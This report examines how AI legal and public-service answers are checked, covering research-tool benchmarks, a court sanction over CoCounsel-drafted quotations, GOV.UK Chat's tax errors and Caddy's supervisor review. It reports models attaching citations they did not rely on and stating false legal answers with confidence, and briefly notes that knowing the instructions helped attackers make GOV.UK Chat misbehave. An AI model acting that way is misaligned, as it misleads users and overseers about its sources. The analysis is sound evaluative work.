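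LexisNexis also released a new version of its tool after the testing ended in April 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that their results do not cover it. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, then allowed it after the first results came out. The only Thomson Reuters tool in those results was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of practice guides rather than case law. That limitation probably explains many of its incomplete answers, although Magesh and colleagues note that the company marketed the library for general legal research.

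The error rates also depend on the choice of questions. Only 80 of the 202 were ordinary research questions, and many of the rest probed known weaknesses of language models. Lawyers do ask about overturned cases and sometimes start from a false premise, but nobody knows how often. The 17% to 33% range is best read as the error rate on a demanding test in 2024 rather than in typical legal work.

### Later tests

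*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of this research, finds that independent tests of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks. The evaluation company Vals AI has tried to make these tests more regular. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) notes that Lexis+ AI withdrew from the sections in the report.

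The company's second report, in October 2025, covered legal research. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered the same 210 questions. Assessors from law firms and universities graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the sources 40%, and presentation the rest. The AI products were accurate 79% to 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the lawyers, who took about 23 minutes per question. On sources, the specialist tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%. The lawyers did better on about a third of the question types, especially those requiring close interpretation.

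Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test was not designed for products like its own. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. When vendors can withhold their results, the published scores will tend to make the industry look better than it is. A newer Vals evaluation from November 2026 covers 23 AI models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). It does not update the scores for research tools.

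Without needing the vendors' agreement, Afane and colleagues put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance to the Westlaw and Lexis tools that survey the law of all fifty states. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed but also reported 596 that did not, sometimes citing unrelated sections. Lexis's made only 97 such false reports but found just 29% of the real laws. Omissions are harder for a lawyer to catch than false reports, because a false report cites a section she can read and an omission leaves no citation to check.

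The answer key, drawn from a compilation that US Department of Labor attorneys spend over six months preparing, also had omissions. For one type of programme, the attorneys listed ten states. STARA, the researchers' own tool, found nine of those and five more that the attorneys had missed. After the researchers corrected the key, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They made the corrections only for STARA, so its corrected score is not comparable with the vendors' scores, which might also change against a better key. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information that the other systems received.

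Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems by combining two search methods with four models. They asked 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code, then split each answer into separate claims. The system that paired GPT-5 with keyword search did best. On data protection, only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20% of its answers contained at least one such claim. This is expected when answers contain about 18 claims each. If each claim has a 1.5% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%. A vendor that reports errors per claim could therefore describe a product very differently from a customer who counts faulty answers.

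Changing only the search method also made a large difference. With GPT-5, the share of faulty answers on data protection rose from 20% with keyword search to 36% with search by meaning. With the older GPT-4, the same change lowered the share from 31% to 20%. A search method that works best with one model may therefore be the wrong choice for its replacement. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

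### Whether the model used the source it cites

All these tests check whether an answer is right or whether the sources support it. A citation can pass such a test even if the model didn't use the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. They call it post-rationalisation when a model writes an answer from its training data and then attaches a passage that fits. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

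Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing version of this test and found that, on questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. The training did not make their citations more faithful, and one agent did slightly worse than the model it came from. None of this work used legal questions, and the gap between the two estimates suggests that the rate of unfaithful citations depends heavily on the model and the method.

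A model's good citations for famous cases are weak evidence that it bases its answers on the sources it cites. It has probably seen the date of *Brown v. Board of Education* thousands of times in training, so it could write "1954" from memory and link to a case that happens to mention the year. That unfaithful citation may do no harm to a lawyer checking one answer, because the link still confirms the date. But if the model does the same with an obscure case, it may write a plausible but wrong year and attach the nearest passage it finds.

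The builder has more reason to worry, because grounding is supposed to let new documents change the answers. After *Dobbs*, a builder could add the decision to the collection, and a model that answers from memory could still give the undue burden test, which *Dobbs* rejected, with a more recent link. A builder can do a rough check by changing a date or a number in a test copy of a source and asking the question again. If the old value comes back, the model is not using the source.

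### When a lawyer skips the check

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, dealt with a well-documented example in 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug trafficking case. He appealed because the trial court had used a stricter sentencing range after finding that he had led others. The court had appointed a lawyer, Steven Howe, to represent him at public expense.

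Howe's office acquired CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, in August 2025. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a member of his staff uploaded the trial court documents and had CoCounsel write a first draft of the appeal brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. He filed the brief on 21 October 2025, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Westlaw CoCounsel Reportedly Generated False Legal Quotations in United States v. Farris*, and later prepared a reply brief in the same way.

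The judges became suspicious because the first brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* adds that the document's metadata listed CoCounsel as the author. When the judges read the brief closely, they found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, though all the sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentencing decision in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had ruled for the defendant on a point irrelevant to Farris, and that defendant had conceded the leadership role that Farris was disputing.

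On 23 February 2026 the court ordered Howe to supply a copy of every source and explain who had written the briefs and how he had checked them. On 9 March he admitted that the quotations came from the AI and that he had not verified the draft properly. On 3 April the court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. It held that citing real cases did not excuse him, and it cited the study by Magesh and colleagues as a warning that tools from trusted providers also make mistakes. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again.

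Howe spent six hours on the draft, so lack of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Howe seems to have used the time to add to the text rather than check it against its sources. A program that searched the cited documents for each quoted phrase could have flagged all three quotations, but someone had to read *Washington* to find out that it was decided the other way.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts such mistakes by what can catch them. The non-profit Free Law Project, which published the guide, offers a free service that checks citations against more than 18 million in its database. The service catches fake cases but would have passed Howe's. A lawyer needs a citator to find out whether a later court has overturned a case, and she needs to read the case to find out whether it has been misstated. Hicks also describes a test by the legal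 AI company Harvey. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped a client's good arguments from earlier filings, which only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice.

Even a check that a case exists can go wrong, because an invented case name may come with a citation number that belongs to a real but unrelated case. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same number. A hurried reader who sees a working link may stop checking.

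### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. It stood at 2,334 when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, published on 23 November. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It excludes accusations that a court did not take up and does not try to count every fake citation. Most cases involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at over 800.

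The total number of cases keeps growing, but perhaps more slowly. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, described the problem as getting worse. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, though the latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the apparent slowdown, and he does not think the total is very large, all things considered. But newer models have not always been better. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1, from late 2025, produced false citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

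The database probably undercounts subtle errors most. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a commercial analysis of 3,609 errors from the database, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are the easiest to find, so their true share of the errors in court filings may well be lower. UNC Law Library points out that the known cases are only those in which someone noticed the error and a court wrote about it. In Howe's case, the name of his file gave the judges one reason to look.

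## GOV.UK Chat, where the reader checks the sources

Howe skipped a check that his profession required. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI chatbot, relies on members of the public to do a similar check, though they have no training in it and no duty to do it. The chatbot answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services using the guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built the chatbot on models from the AI company Anthropic.

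No official sees an answer from GOV.UK Chat before the user does. In the tool's official transparency record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT* (2025), the entry on human review mentions no one but the user, who can see which pages the answer came from and check them.

### From question to answer

A simple program first rejects any question in which it finds a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then decides what kind of question it has received, a step that the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls question routing. The model can return a greeting, decline a request for advice or a question unrelated to government, or pass the question on for an answer. If the question is ambiguous, the tool can ask the user what she means. Someone who types "How much can I get?" might have any of a dozen benefits in mind, and a wrong guess would give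 her a fluent answer about the wrong benefit.

Questions that get through go to a RAG system. It searches about 100,000 of the site's more than 700,000 pages, because GDS filters out documents that are likely to contain personal data or that don't suit a chatbot. The system also ranks current guidance above other pages with similar wording, which should help with the problem the legal research tools had with outdated sources. GDS instructs the model to use only the passages it receives and to ignore its training data. Where the guidance covers only part of a question, GDS prefers a partial answer with the gap made clear. Another language model call then checks the draft for advice, tone and quality, and the tool withholds drafts that fail.

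Every answer includes links to the pages it is based on and a reminder to check them. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes three introductory screens for new users. One explains what the tool is for, one warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check answers, and one covers the use of their data.

Users can see the sources but not the instructions. The Government Digital Service decided to publish most of the tool's code but keep the instructions private. Its *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that, in testing, access to the instructions gave attackers a significant advantage in making the system misbehave. Without the instructions, however, an outsider who notices a recurring omission cannot tell whether an instruction caused it.

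### What the pilots measured

For its first experiment, GDS invited 1,000 people to try a version built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and it published the results in January 2024. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. A few contained made-up information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The system also handled guidance a whole page at a time, and some pages were too long for it to use. The later version addresses these faults by splitting pages into sections, sorting questions before answering and asking for clarification.

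Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked a version in the GOV.UK app 2,670 questions over four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. It credits the agency's data scientists and advances in the underlying models, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the workflow.

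Users' opinions hardly changed. In the first experiment, nearly 70% of the 157 people surveyed found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The latest figures are 73% and 64%, apparently from only 45 responses. A survey that small could easily miss a real change, and slow answers may have held satisfaction down. But these figures are no evidence that users can tell a more accurate version from a less accurate one.

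Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers, and they count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. An answer can therefore fail without containing a false statement. Suppose a parent asks whether she qualifies for funded childcare and how to apply, and the tool correctly explains who qualifies but says nothing about applying. GDS says that inaccurate answers often cover some parts of a question but not others. That account doesn't break down inaccurate answers by type of failure, although GDS's developers treat factual accuracy and completeness as separate criteria. The breakdown matters because readers know to keep looking when an answer states that it is incomplete, but have no such prompt when it omits an exception without saying so.

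The accuracy figure also needs to be read alongside the answer rate, which GDS says is now 88% of questions within the tool's scope. If the 90% applies to the questions it answers, then out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get a faulty one and 12 get none. GDS could raise the accuracy figure just by making the tool more cautious. If it declined another 18 questions, including six of the nine it now gets wrong, accuracy would rise to about 96%, but only 67 people would get an accurate answer. Sparing six people a wrong answer would leave 12 others without a right one. That might be worthwhile for questions about tax but not for questions about replacing a lost driving licence.

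### Whether readers check

In the earlier formula, the detection rate, d, depends entirely on the user. If three users in ten opened a link and half of those noticed the fault, d would be 15%. An error rate of 10% would then fall only to 8.5%, even if everyone who noticed a fault went on to find the right answer.

Those shares are invented, because GDS does not report how often people opened the links in its account of the pilots. It may well have the data, since it analysed 4,764 user journeys in the web pilot. It reports that people appreciated being able to check answers at the source, but some of them may never have opened a link.

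Other findings give some reason for doubt. In the first experiment, some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. App users told GDS that the tool seemed more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot. In a separate November 2023 trial of chatbot designs, the Behavioural Insights Team (2024) found that 46% of people who saw no chatbot considered AI trustworthy, and that full-page chatbots raised this share by 13 percentage points. A version that mentioned the risks of AI did not change that trust. The trial measured what people said about AI rather than whether they checked its answers, but it suggests that a warning has little effect on its own.

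Some people could not easily check the sources. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports, citing the app's accessibility statement of March 2026, that Android users who navigate with an external keyboard could not select individual links in the chatbot's answers. The government had not confirmed a fix when the article appeared.

### The tax questions

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the chatbot's answers in detail.

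LITRG first asked whether someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly said that this was below £10,000, the level at which savings income requires a return. It added that the person might still need to file for other reasons, and explained how the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), collects tax from people who don't file. LITRG considered the answer comprehensive and useful.

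The second question was whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax. The chatbot's answer was no. But tax law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the rise in the house's value even though she received no money. A user who assumed that gifts are tax-free would have had little reason to open a link. If she did, she would have needed to realise that "disposal" includes giving something away.

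LITRG's third question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating costs. The chatbot's answer began with "no". That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but someone whose total taxable income is above £35,000 may have to repay the money. The answer also suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance, so a careful reader could have found the condition. LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line. Putting the condition before the "no" would probably help more than adding another warning.

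LITRG did not give a score, but its results suggested an accuracy below 90% on tax. It cautioned that its sample was much smaller than GDS's and covered only one subject. Tax may be harder than average, though it is also among the subjects people ask about most.

*Government launches AI chatbot*, from the consumer organisation Which?, notes that the tool will not act as a tax adviser. When the writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, the tool repeatedly refused to answer, once saying that its answer had not met the content guidelines. Yet it had given LITRG the false answer about the sister's house. A filter for advice can block a reasonable question that sounds like a request for advice and still let through a factual mistake stated with confidence.

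The same writer asked about tax on rental income. Which? reports that the chatbot correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the deadline for new landlords to register. It left out that a landlord must choose between this allowance and deducting actual expenses. It also did not mention Making Tax Digital, new rules that have applied since April 2026 to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. The chatbot gave a detailed answer, with the thresholds and dates, only when the writer asked about those rules directly, which a landlord who had never heard of them would not know to do.

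Links help least with omissions of this kind, because they lead to the pages the answer used, and the missing rule may be on another page. The collection also excludes HMRC's manuals, the detailed guidance HMRC writes for its staff, as Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out. Where the general guidance simplifies a rule, the answer may match the page it links to, and both may leave out the exception that applies.

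Answers are easier to check when they come from a database query. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Launches AI Chatbot for Federal Workforce Data*, a chatbot that the US government launched in October 2026 shows the query behind each answer, and the numbers come from the database rather than the model. A user can see whether the query covered the right year. Tax guidance can't be queried this way, but GOV.UK Chat could show the supporting sentence beside each claim.

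### The release, and HMRC's separate assistant

GDS opened the tool to app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says the tool performed at the same level as in the recent pilot but gives no new percentage, so the 90% remains the latest published accuracy figure. In August GDS still called the tool experimental. It remains available only in the app, and GDS plans to explore a website version.

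HMRC's digital assistant also answers tax questions, but it is a separate system from GOV.UK Chat. It uses Microsoft software to match each question to a prewritten answer, according to HMRC's June 2025 transparency record. If the match is uncertain, it asks the user to rephrase or choose between possible meanings, and in many cases the user can switch to a web chat with a human adviser. Between April 2024 and early March 2025, the assistant handled 5.48 million interactions and about 909,000 people switched to web chat. GOV.UK Chat does not yet offer such a handover, though GDS is working on one.

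Because people write the HMRC assistant's answers beforehand, it cannot invent a rule, but it can still pick the wrong answer. In a test in March 2025, it recognised the subject of 83% of questions on subjects it covered. That figure measures how often it matched a question to the right subject, so it is not comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 90%. Relying on prewritten answers also limits the questions it can handle. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Where will people go for help now HMRC customer forums have closed* found that the assistant coped only with very basic or very clearly worded questions.

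### Is it better than searching alone?

The strongest argument for GOV.UK Chat is that most of its users would otherwise have no one to check their understanding either. They would search a large website alone and could also miss the rule about gifts. The chatbot answers in 10.7 seconds on average, at any hour, and can combine information from several pages. GDS also says it scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer AI assistants, which people might use instead.

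According to the transparency record, users found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only comparable to the site's search. The first experiment did not compare the chatbot with search. A more useful test would measure how often people get the right answer with each method, but GDS's reports on the pilots don't include these figures.

The chatbot's reach is potentially large but was still small at launch. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May. GOV.UK had around a billion visits in 2025, according to Government Transformation's *New data reveals growth in GOV.UK website and app use*. The government hopes for much wider use, and a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, cites unspecified research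 suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions.

Having an official check each answer before the user sees it would slow the tool down, especially at night. Staff time is less of an obstacle than it seems. The tool received about 300 questions a day in its first seven weeks, and at three minutes each (an invented figure), officials could check the answers in about 15 hours of work a day. If the tool handled half of HMRC's roughly 100,000 daily calls, checking would take 2,500 hours a day, but answering those calls by phone presumably takes longer.

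However, the design leaves the final check to the user, who is often the person least able to make it. *GOV.UK app* (Cummings, 2026) lists some of the questions people have asked, including "is there financial help for someone who is unable to work?" The person asking may be ill or short of money and does not know the rules, so if the answer leaves out a benefit, she may never claim it. The risk seems worth taking for simple questions, such as how to renew a licence, but it is much harder to justify for a question like the one about the sister's house, where a false "no" stops the user from looking further and could lead to a large tax bill.

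The user also bears the legal risk. Which? explains that a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. Incorrect advice from HMRC can bind HMRC only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Since the chatbot repeatedly tells people to check its answers, Which? thinks they are unlikely to escape a penalty by blaming the chatbot. The warnings may therefore do more to weaken users' later claims than to prevent mistakes. LITRG advises people to take screenshots of the answers.

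GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so when it learns of an error, it can look for other cases of it. Which? reports that GDS stores them separately from the identities people use to sign in. This protects users' privacy, but it may also make it hard for GDS to warn someone who has already acted on a wrong answer, for example by giving her sister a house.

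## Caddy, where a supervisor approves every answer

Citizens Advice, a network of local charities in England and Wales, gives free help with debt, benefits, housing and similar problems. Its AI assistant, Caddy, covers some of the same topics as GOV.UK Chat, but advisers put questions to it on clients' behalf. In the original design, a supervisor has to approve each answer before the adviser sees it.

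The Citizens Advice charity for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built the prototype with the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team now in the Government Digital Service. Stuart Pearson, the charity's head of innovation, told the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations that the prototype took about four weeks and a sturdier version about a year (*Building Caddy*, 2025). People worked on the project roughly two days a week, and it had no direct funding.

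### From the adviser's question to the client

Before Caddy, a trainee with a difficult case messaged a supervisor, who worked out the legal issues and suggested what to do. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, based on a talk Pearson gave in March 2025, explains that supervisors could not keep up with the questions and clients had to wait.

Suppose a woman who receives Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone disabled, asks whether she can take a part-time job. The adviser types the question into the office's chat software. Caddy, a RAG system, searches GOV.UK and AdviserNet, the charity's reference library. It passes what it finds to a language model, which in March 2025 was Anthropic's Claude. The model drafts an answer with links: she can work as long as her weekly earnings don't exceed a set limit.

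The draft goes to a supervisor, who can type comments and then presses thumbs up or down. In this case she might add that the limit applies to earnings after certain deductions, such as half of any pension contributions. If she approves the draft, the adviser receives it with her comments. If she rejects it, the adviser sees only her comments, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in her own words, and nobody checks that explanation.

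### What a supervisor can and cannot notice

An adviser usually asks Caddy a question because she doesn't know the answer. She can open the links and confirm that the weekly limit is right, but she is unlikely to notice that the answer omits the rule about deductions if she has never heard of it. A supervisor who has advised dozens of carers will probably remember the rule. Expert review is therefore one of the few checks that can catch an omission without rereading the whole source. The supervisor also has no client waiting on the line, which should make it easier to reject a plausible draft.

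However, the supervisor knows only what the adviser typed. The client may have mentioned that she also gets Universal Credit, which falls as earnings rise. If the adviser leaves this out, the supervisor can approve an answer that is right about Carer's Allowance but misleads the client about how much better off she will be. Only the adviser can spot this, and she may check less carefully once an expert has approved the answer.

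With Caddy, the supervisor starts from a draft instead of answering from her own knowledge as she used to. This saves typing but exposes her to automation bias.

The supervisor's approval also has a regulatory purpose. Organisations need accreditation to give immigration advice, and Pearson told SCVO that Caddy meets the requirements because a supervisor working under the charity's accreditation approves every answer.

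### The trial

i.AI and Citizens Advice tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial. According to i.AI's project page, *Caddy*, 80% of the responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and a validated answer took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results come from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, and that the advisers themselves reported whether they could resolve the issue.

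These summaries leave out how many advisers took part, how many calls the control group handled, and whether the researchers randomised advisers, offices or calls. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* notes that i.AI has published a full evaluation report for Consult, its tool for analysing public consultations. No comparable report on Caddy seems to be public. The number of advisers matters because a thousand calls handled by fifteen advisers would be much weaker evidence about advisers in general than the same number handled by two hundred.

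The comparisons also lack a baseline. If "twice as likely" compares the shares of advisers who reported confidence, that share could have risen from 45% to 90% or from 5% to 10%. The UK government's press release *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* (2025) makes a different claim, describing advisers as "twice as confident in providing accurate answers".

The confidence result is ambiguous because advisers with Caddy received an expert's approval along with the AI's draft, and the approval alone could have reassured them. It's also unclear how easily the control group could reach a supervisor. Resolution has a similar weakness, because a wrong answer can appear to settle the matter during the call, and the carer would discover the mistake weeks later, when her benefit stopped.

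### How much time Caddy saved

The published accounts agree that Caddy roughly halved something, but they differ on what it was.

| Account | What fell | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Law School | Response time | "50%", from 10 minutes to 4 |
| Sky News | Average length of a phone call | From 8 minutes to 4 |
| VUX World | Average handle time | 50% |
| UK government | Response time | "could halve" |

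The Sky News report appears on Newsio (2025), and the third figure comes from a podcast, VUX World's *Responsible AI, Real Results with Citizens Advice*. A fall from ten minutes to four is 60%, not 50%. The Sky News figure is hard to reconcile with the trial, because a call that includes a four-minute wait for an answer can hardly last only four minutes when the client also has to describe her problem and hear the advice. Most likely, four minutes was the time from the adviser's question to a validated answer, and the earlier wait was eight to ten minutes.

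None of these figures measures the supervisor's time separately. Advisers could get answers in half the time while supervisors spent just as long on each question, which would leave supervisors as scarce as before.

### Why an approval rate is not an accuracy rate

Stanford Law School's account treats the 80% approval rate as meaning that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. But supervisors can approve wrong answers, and they can edit correct ones to add a detail or soften the tone. Using the earlier symbols e for the model's error rate and d for the detection rate, and letting g be the chance that a supervisor edits or rejects a correct draft:

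share approved unchanged = (1 − e)(1 − g) + e(1 − d)

Very different combinations of model and supervisor can produce the same 80%. The table gives three invented examples, each with 1,000 drafts.

| | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts edited or rejected | Approved unchanged | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, fussy supervisors | 40 | 30 | 170 | 800 | 10 |
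| Middling model, perfect supervisors | 200 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Weak model, hurried supervisors | 300 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 100 |

Testing more calls would not show which of these is closest to the truth. The approval rate can also rise because supervisors miss more errors. If the hurried supervisors caught only 150 of the 300 wrong drafts, the rate would rise to 85% and 150 clients would get a wrong answer.

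A pilot by the Money Advice Trust, the charity that runs National Debtline, shows the difference between a letter being ready to send and being correct. After a call, the charity sends the client a letter confirming the advice. In the pilot, an AI model wrote these letters from call transcripts and client records, and advisers checked them. Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, reports that over 45% were ready to send and a further 47% needed only two or three minutes of editing. Money Advice Trust's *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026) gives detailed findings from the 20 advisers in each round.

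| Advisers' finding | First round (191 letters) | Second round (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter reported the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Something was missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Something did not belong | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Wording was inaccurate or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| None of these faults | 34.6% | 46.2% |

Advisers rated 48.1% of letters fit to send as they were and only 7.3% unsuitable even with a quick edit. If those ratings come from the second round, about 70 letters misreported the advice but only 27 were rated unsuitable. In that case, advisers must have judged at least 43 letters with wrong advice fit to send, either unchanged or after a short edit. An edit may well have fixed most of them, but the 92.7% suitability rate is not an accuracy rate. The charity also could not send the best 48% unread, because it can identify them only after an adviser has read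 them.

Refining the model between rounds reduced errors in what the letters said, but the share of letters with something missing stayed the same. That share may be too low, because advisers compared the letters with what they expected to see and could have forgotten part of a call. They were well placed to notice a letter that misreported their advice, but a letter that accurately repeated wrong advice would pass their check.

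Measuring accuracy requires a judgement independent of the approval decision. For Caddy, experts who had not seen the supervisors' decisions could grade a random sample of approved and rejected drafts against the current rules. The Government Digital Service has subject experts grade GOV.UK Chat's answers, and i.AI used expert review in Medguard, a study of AI for checking patients' prescriptions. According to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*, the AI detected every known prescribing issue in 277 cases that experts reviewed. Yet it found all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of them, so a test that counted only detection would have greatly overstated its performance.

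Another option is to test what the adviser tells the client. *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot for caseworkers who guide people through American benefit programmes. The trial measured the caseworkers' own accuracy, which the chatbot improved by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. A similar test of Caddy would count mistakes that advisers make after a supervisor approves the answer.

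### Relieving the supervisors

Citizens Advice built Caddy partly because it had too few supervisors, but supervisors must still approve every answer. Advisers may also ask more questions if they find Caddy easier to use than messaging a colleague. At a public session, someone asked Pearson whether the money spent on supervisors' checks would be better spent on training. He called the checks a crucial safeguard, but said the charity planned to automate responses that were consistently correct.

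Some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Stanford Law School reports that the team was exploring this for experienced advisers. An experienced adviser may know nearly as much as a supervisor, and she has heard the client. But she would be checking an answer to a question she had to ask, with the client waiting. Someone would also have to decide which questions are low-risk before knowing the answers. Whether a carer can take a part-time job sounds like a simple question, but an adviser could easily approve the draft that leaves out the deductions.

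Self-approval would also reduce what the charity learns about Caddy's mistakes, because supervisors' edits and rejections show where the sources lack detail or the model performs poorly. In the pilot, the team traced weak answers to vague questions and to gaps in the two sources, particularly on specialised welfare and debt problems. Supervisors could still check a sample of self-approved answers afterwards, perhaps one in ten. That would reveal a pattern of errors, but too late to help the clients concerned unless an adviser called them back.

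The team also proposed a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review, and that might later support a chatbot for clients with basic questions. A supervisor can't spend half an hour on every call, but three experts could spend an hour on an answer that advisers will use 500 times. If they later found a mistake, they would only have to correct it once.

In exchange, the charity would accept new kinds of error. Benefit rates and rules change, so a stored answer that was accurate can become wrong. An answer can also be true in general but wrong for a particular client. A system that matches questions to stored answers can choose the wrong one, as HMRC's digital assistant sometimes does. Any mistake the experts miss in an answer would reach everyone who asks that question. If the team picked answers that supervisors had repeatedly approved, it could also store the errors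 that supervisors tend to overlook.

A chatbot for clients would go further and break the charity's principle that clients always speak to a human. For immigration questions, either proposal would remove the supervisor's validation that Pearson relied on for Caddy's compliance. A cautious version might keep supervisors for immigration questions and use stored answers, each with an expiry date, for stable facts such as how to request a form.

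An experiment at the UK's Department for Education instead gave the tool to the experts themselves. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, published in May 2026 by dxw, a digital agency that worked on the experiment, describes a central team of experts that answers regional officers' questions about policy. Over three months, the project team built two AI assistants that searched the department's guidance and linked to specific sections. The experts first judged the answers to old questions, then used an assistant on new ones for two weeks and kept diaries.

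The assistants helped most when the answer was in long documents on a single subject. They did badly when it depended on judgement or local circumstances, but they could still find the national guidance that an expert needed to apply her local knowledge. dxw gives no accuracy figures, so its findings mainly show where such a tool is useful. Here the expert uses the AI for research and writes the answer herself, rather than approving a draft that someone else requested. That probably makes it easier for her to keep her own view of the case, but she still has to handle every question.

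### What happened to Caddy

Caddy began at two centres in Greater Manchester in 2024, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*. It had reached six offices by early 2025, and Citizens Advice planned a national rollout that year. In July 2025 the government announced that it had released Caddy's code for anyone to use and that a Cabinet Office team was using Caddy to look up guidance on grant decisions. Citizens Advice was still using the tool in six call centres.

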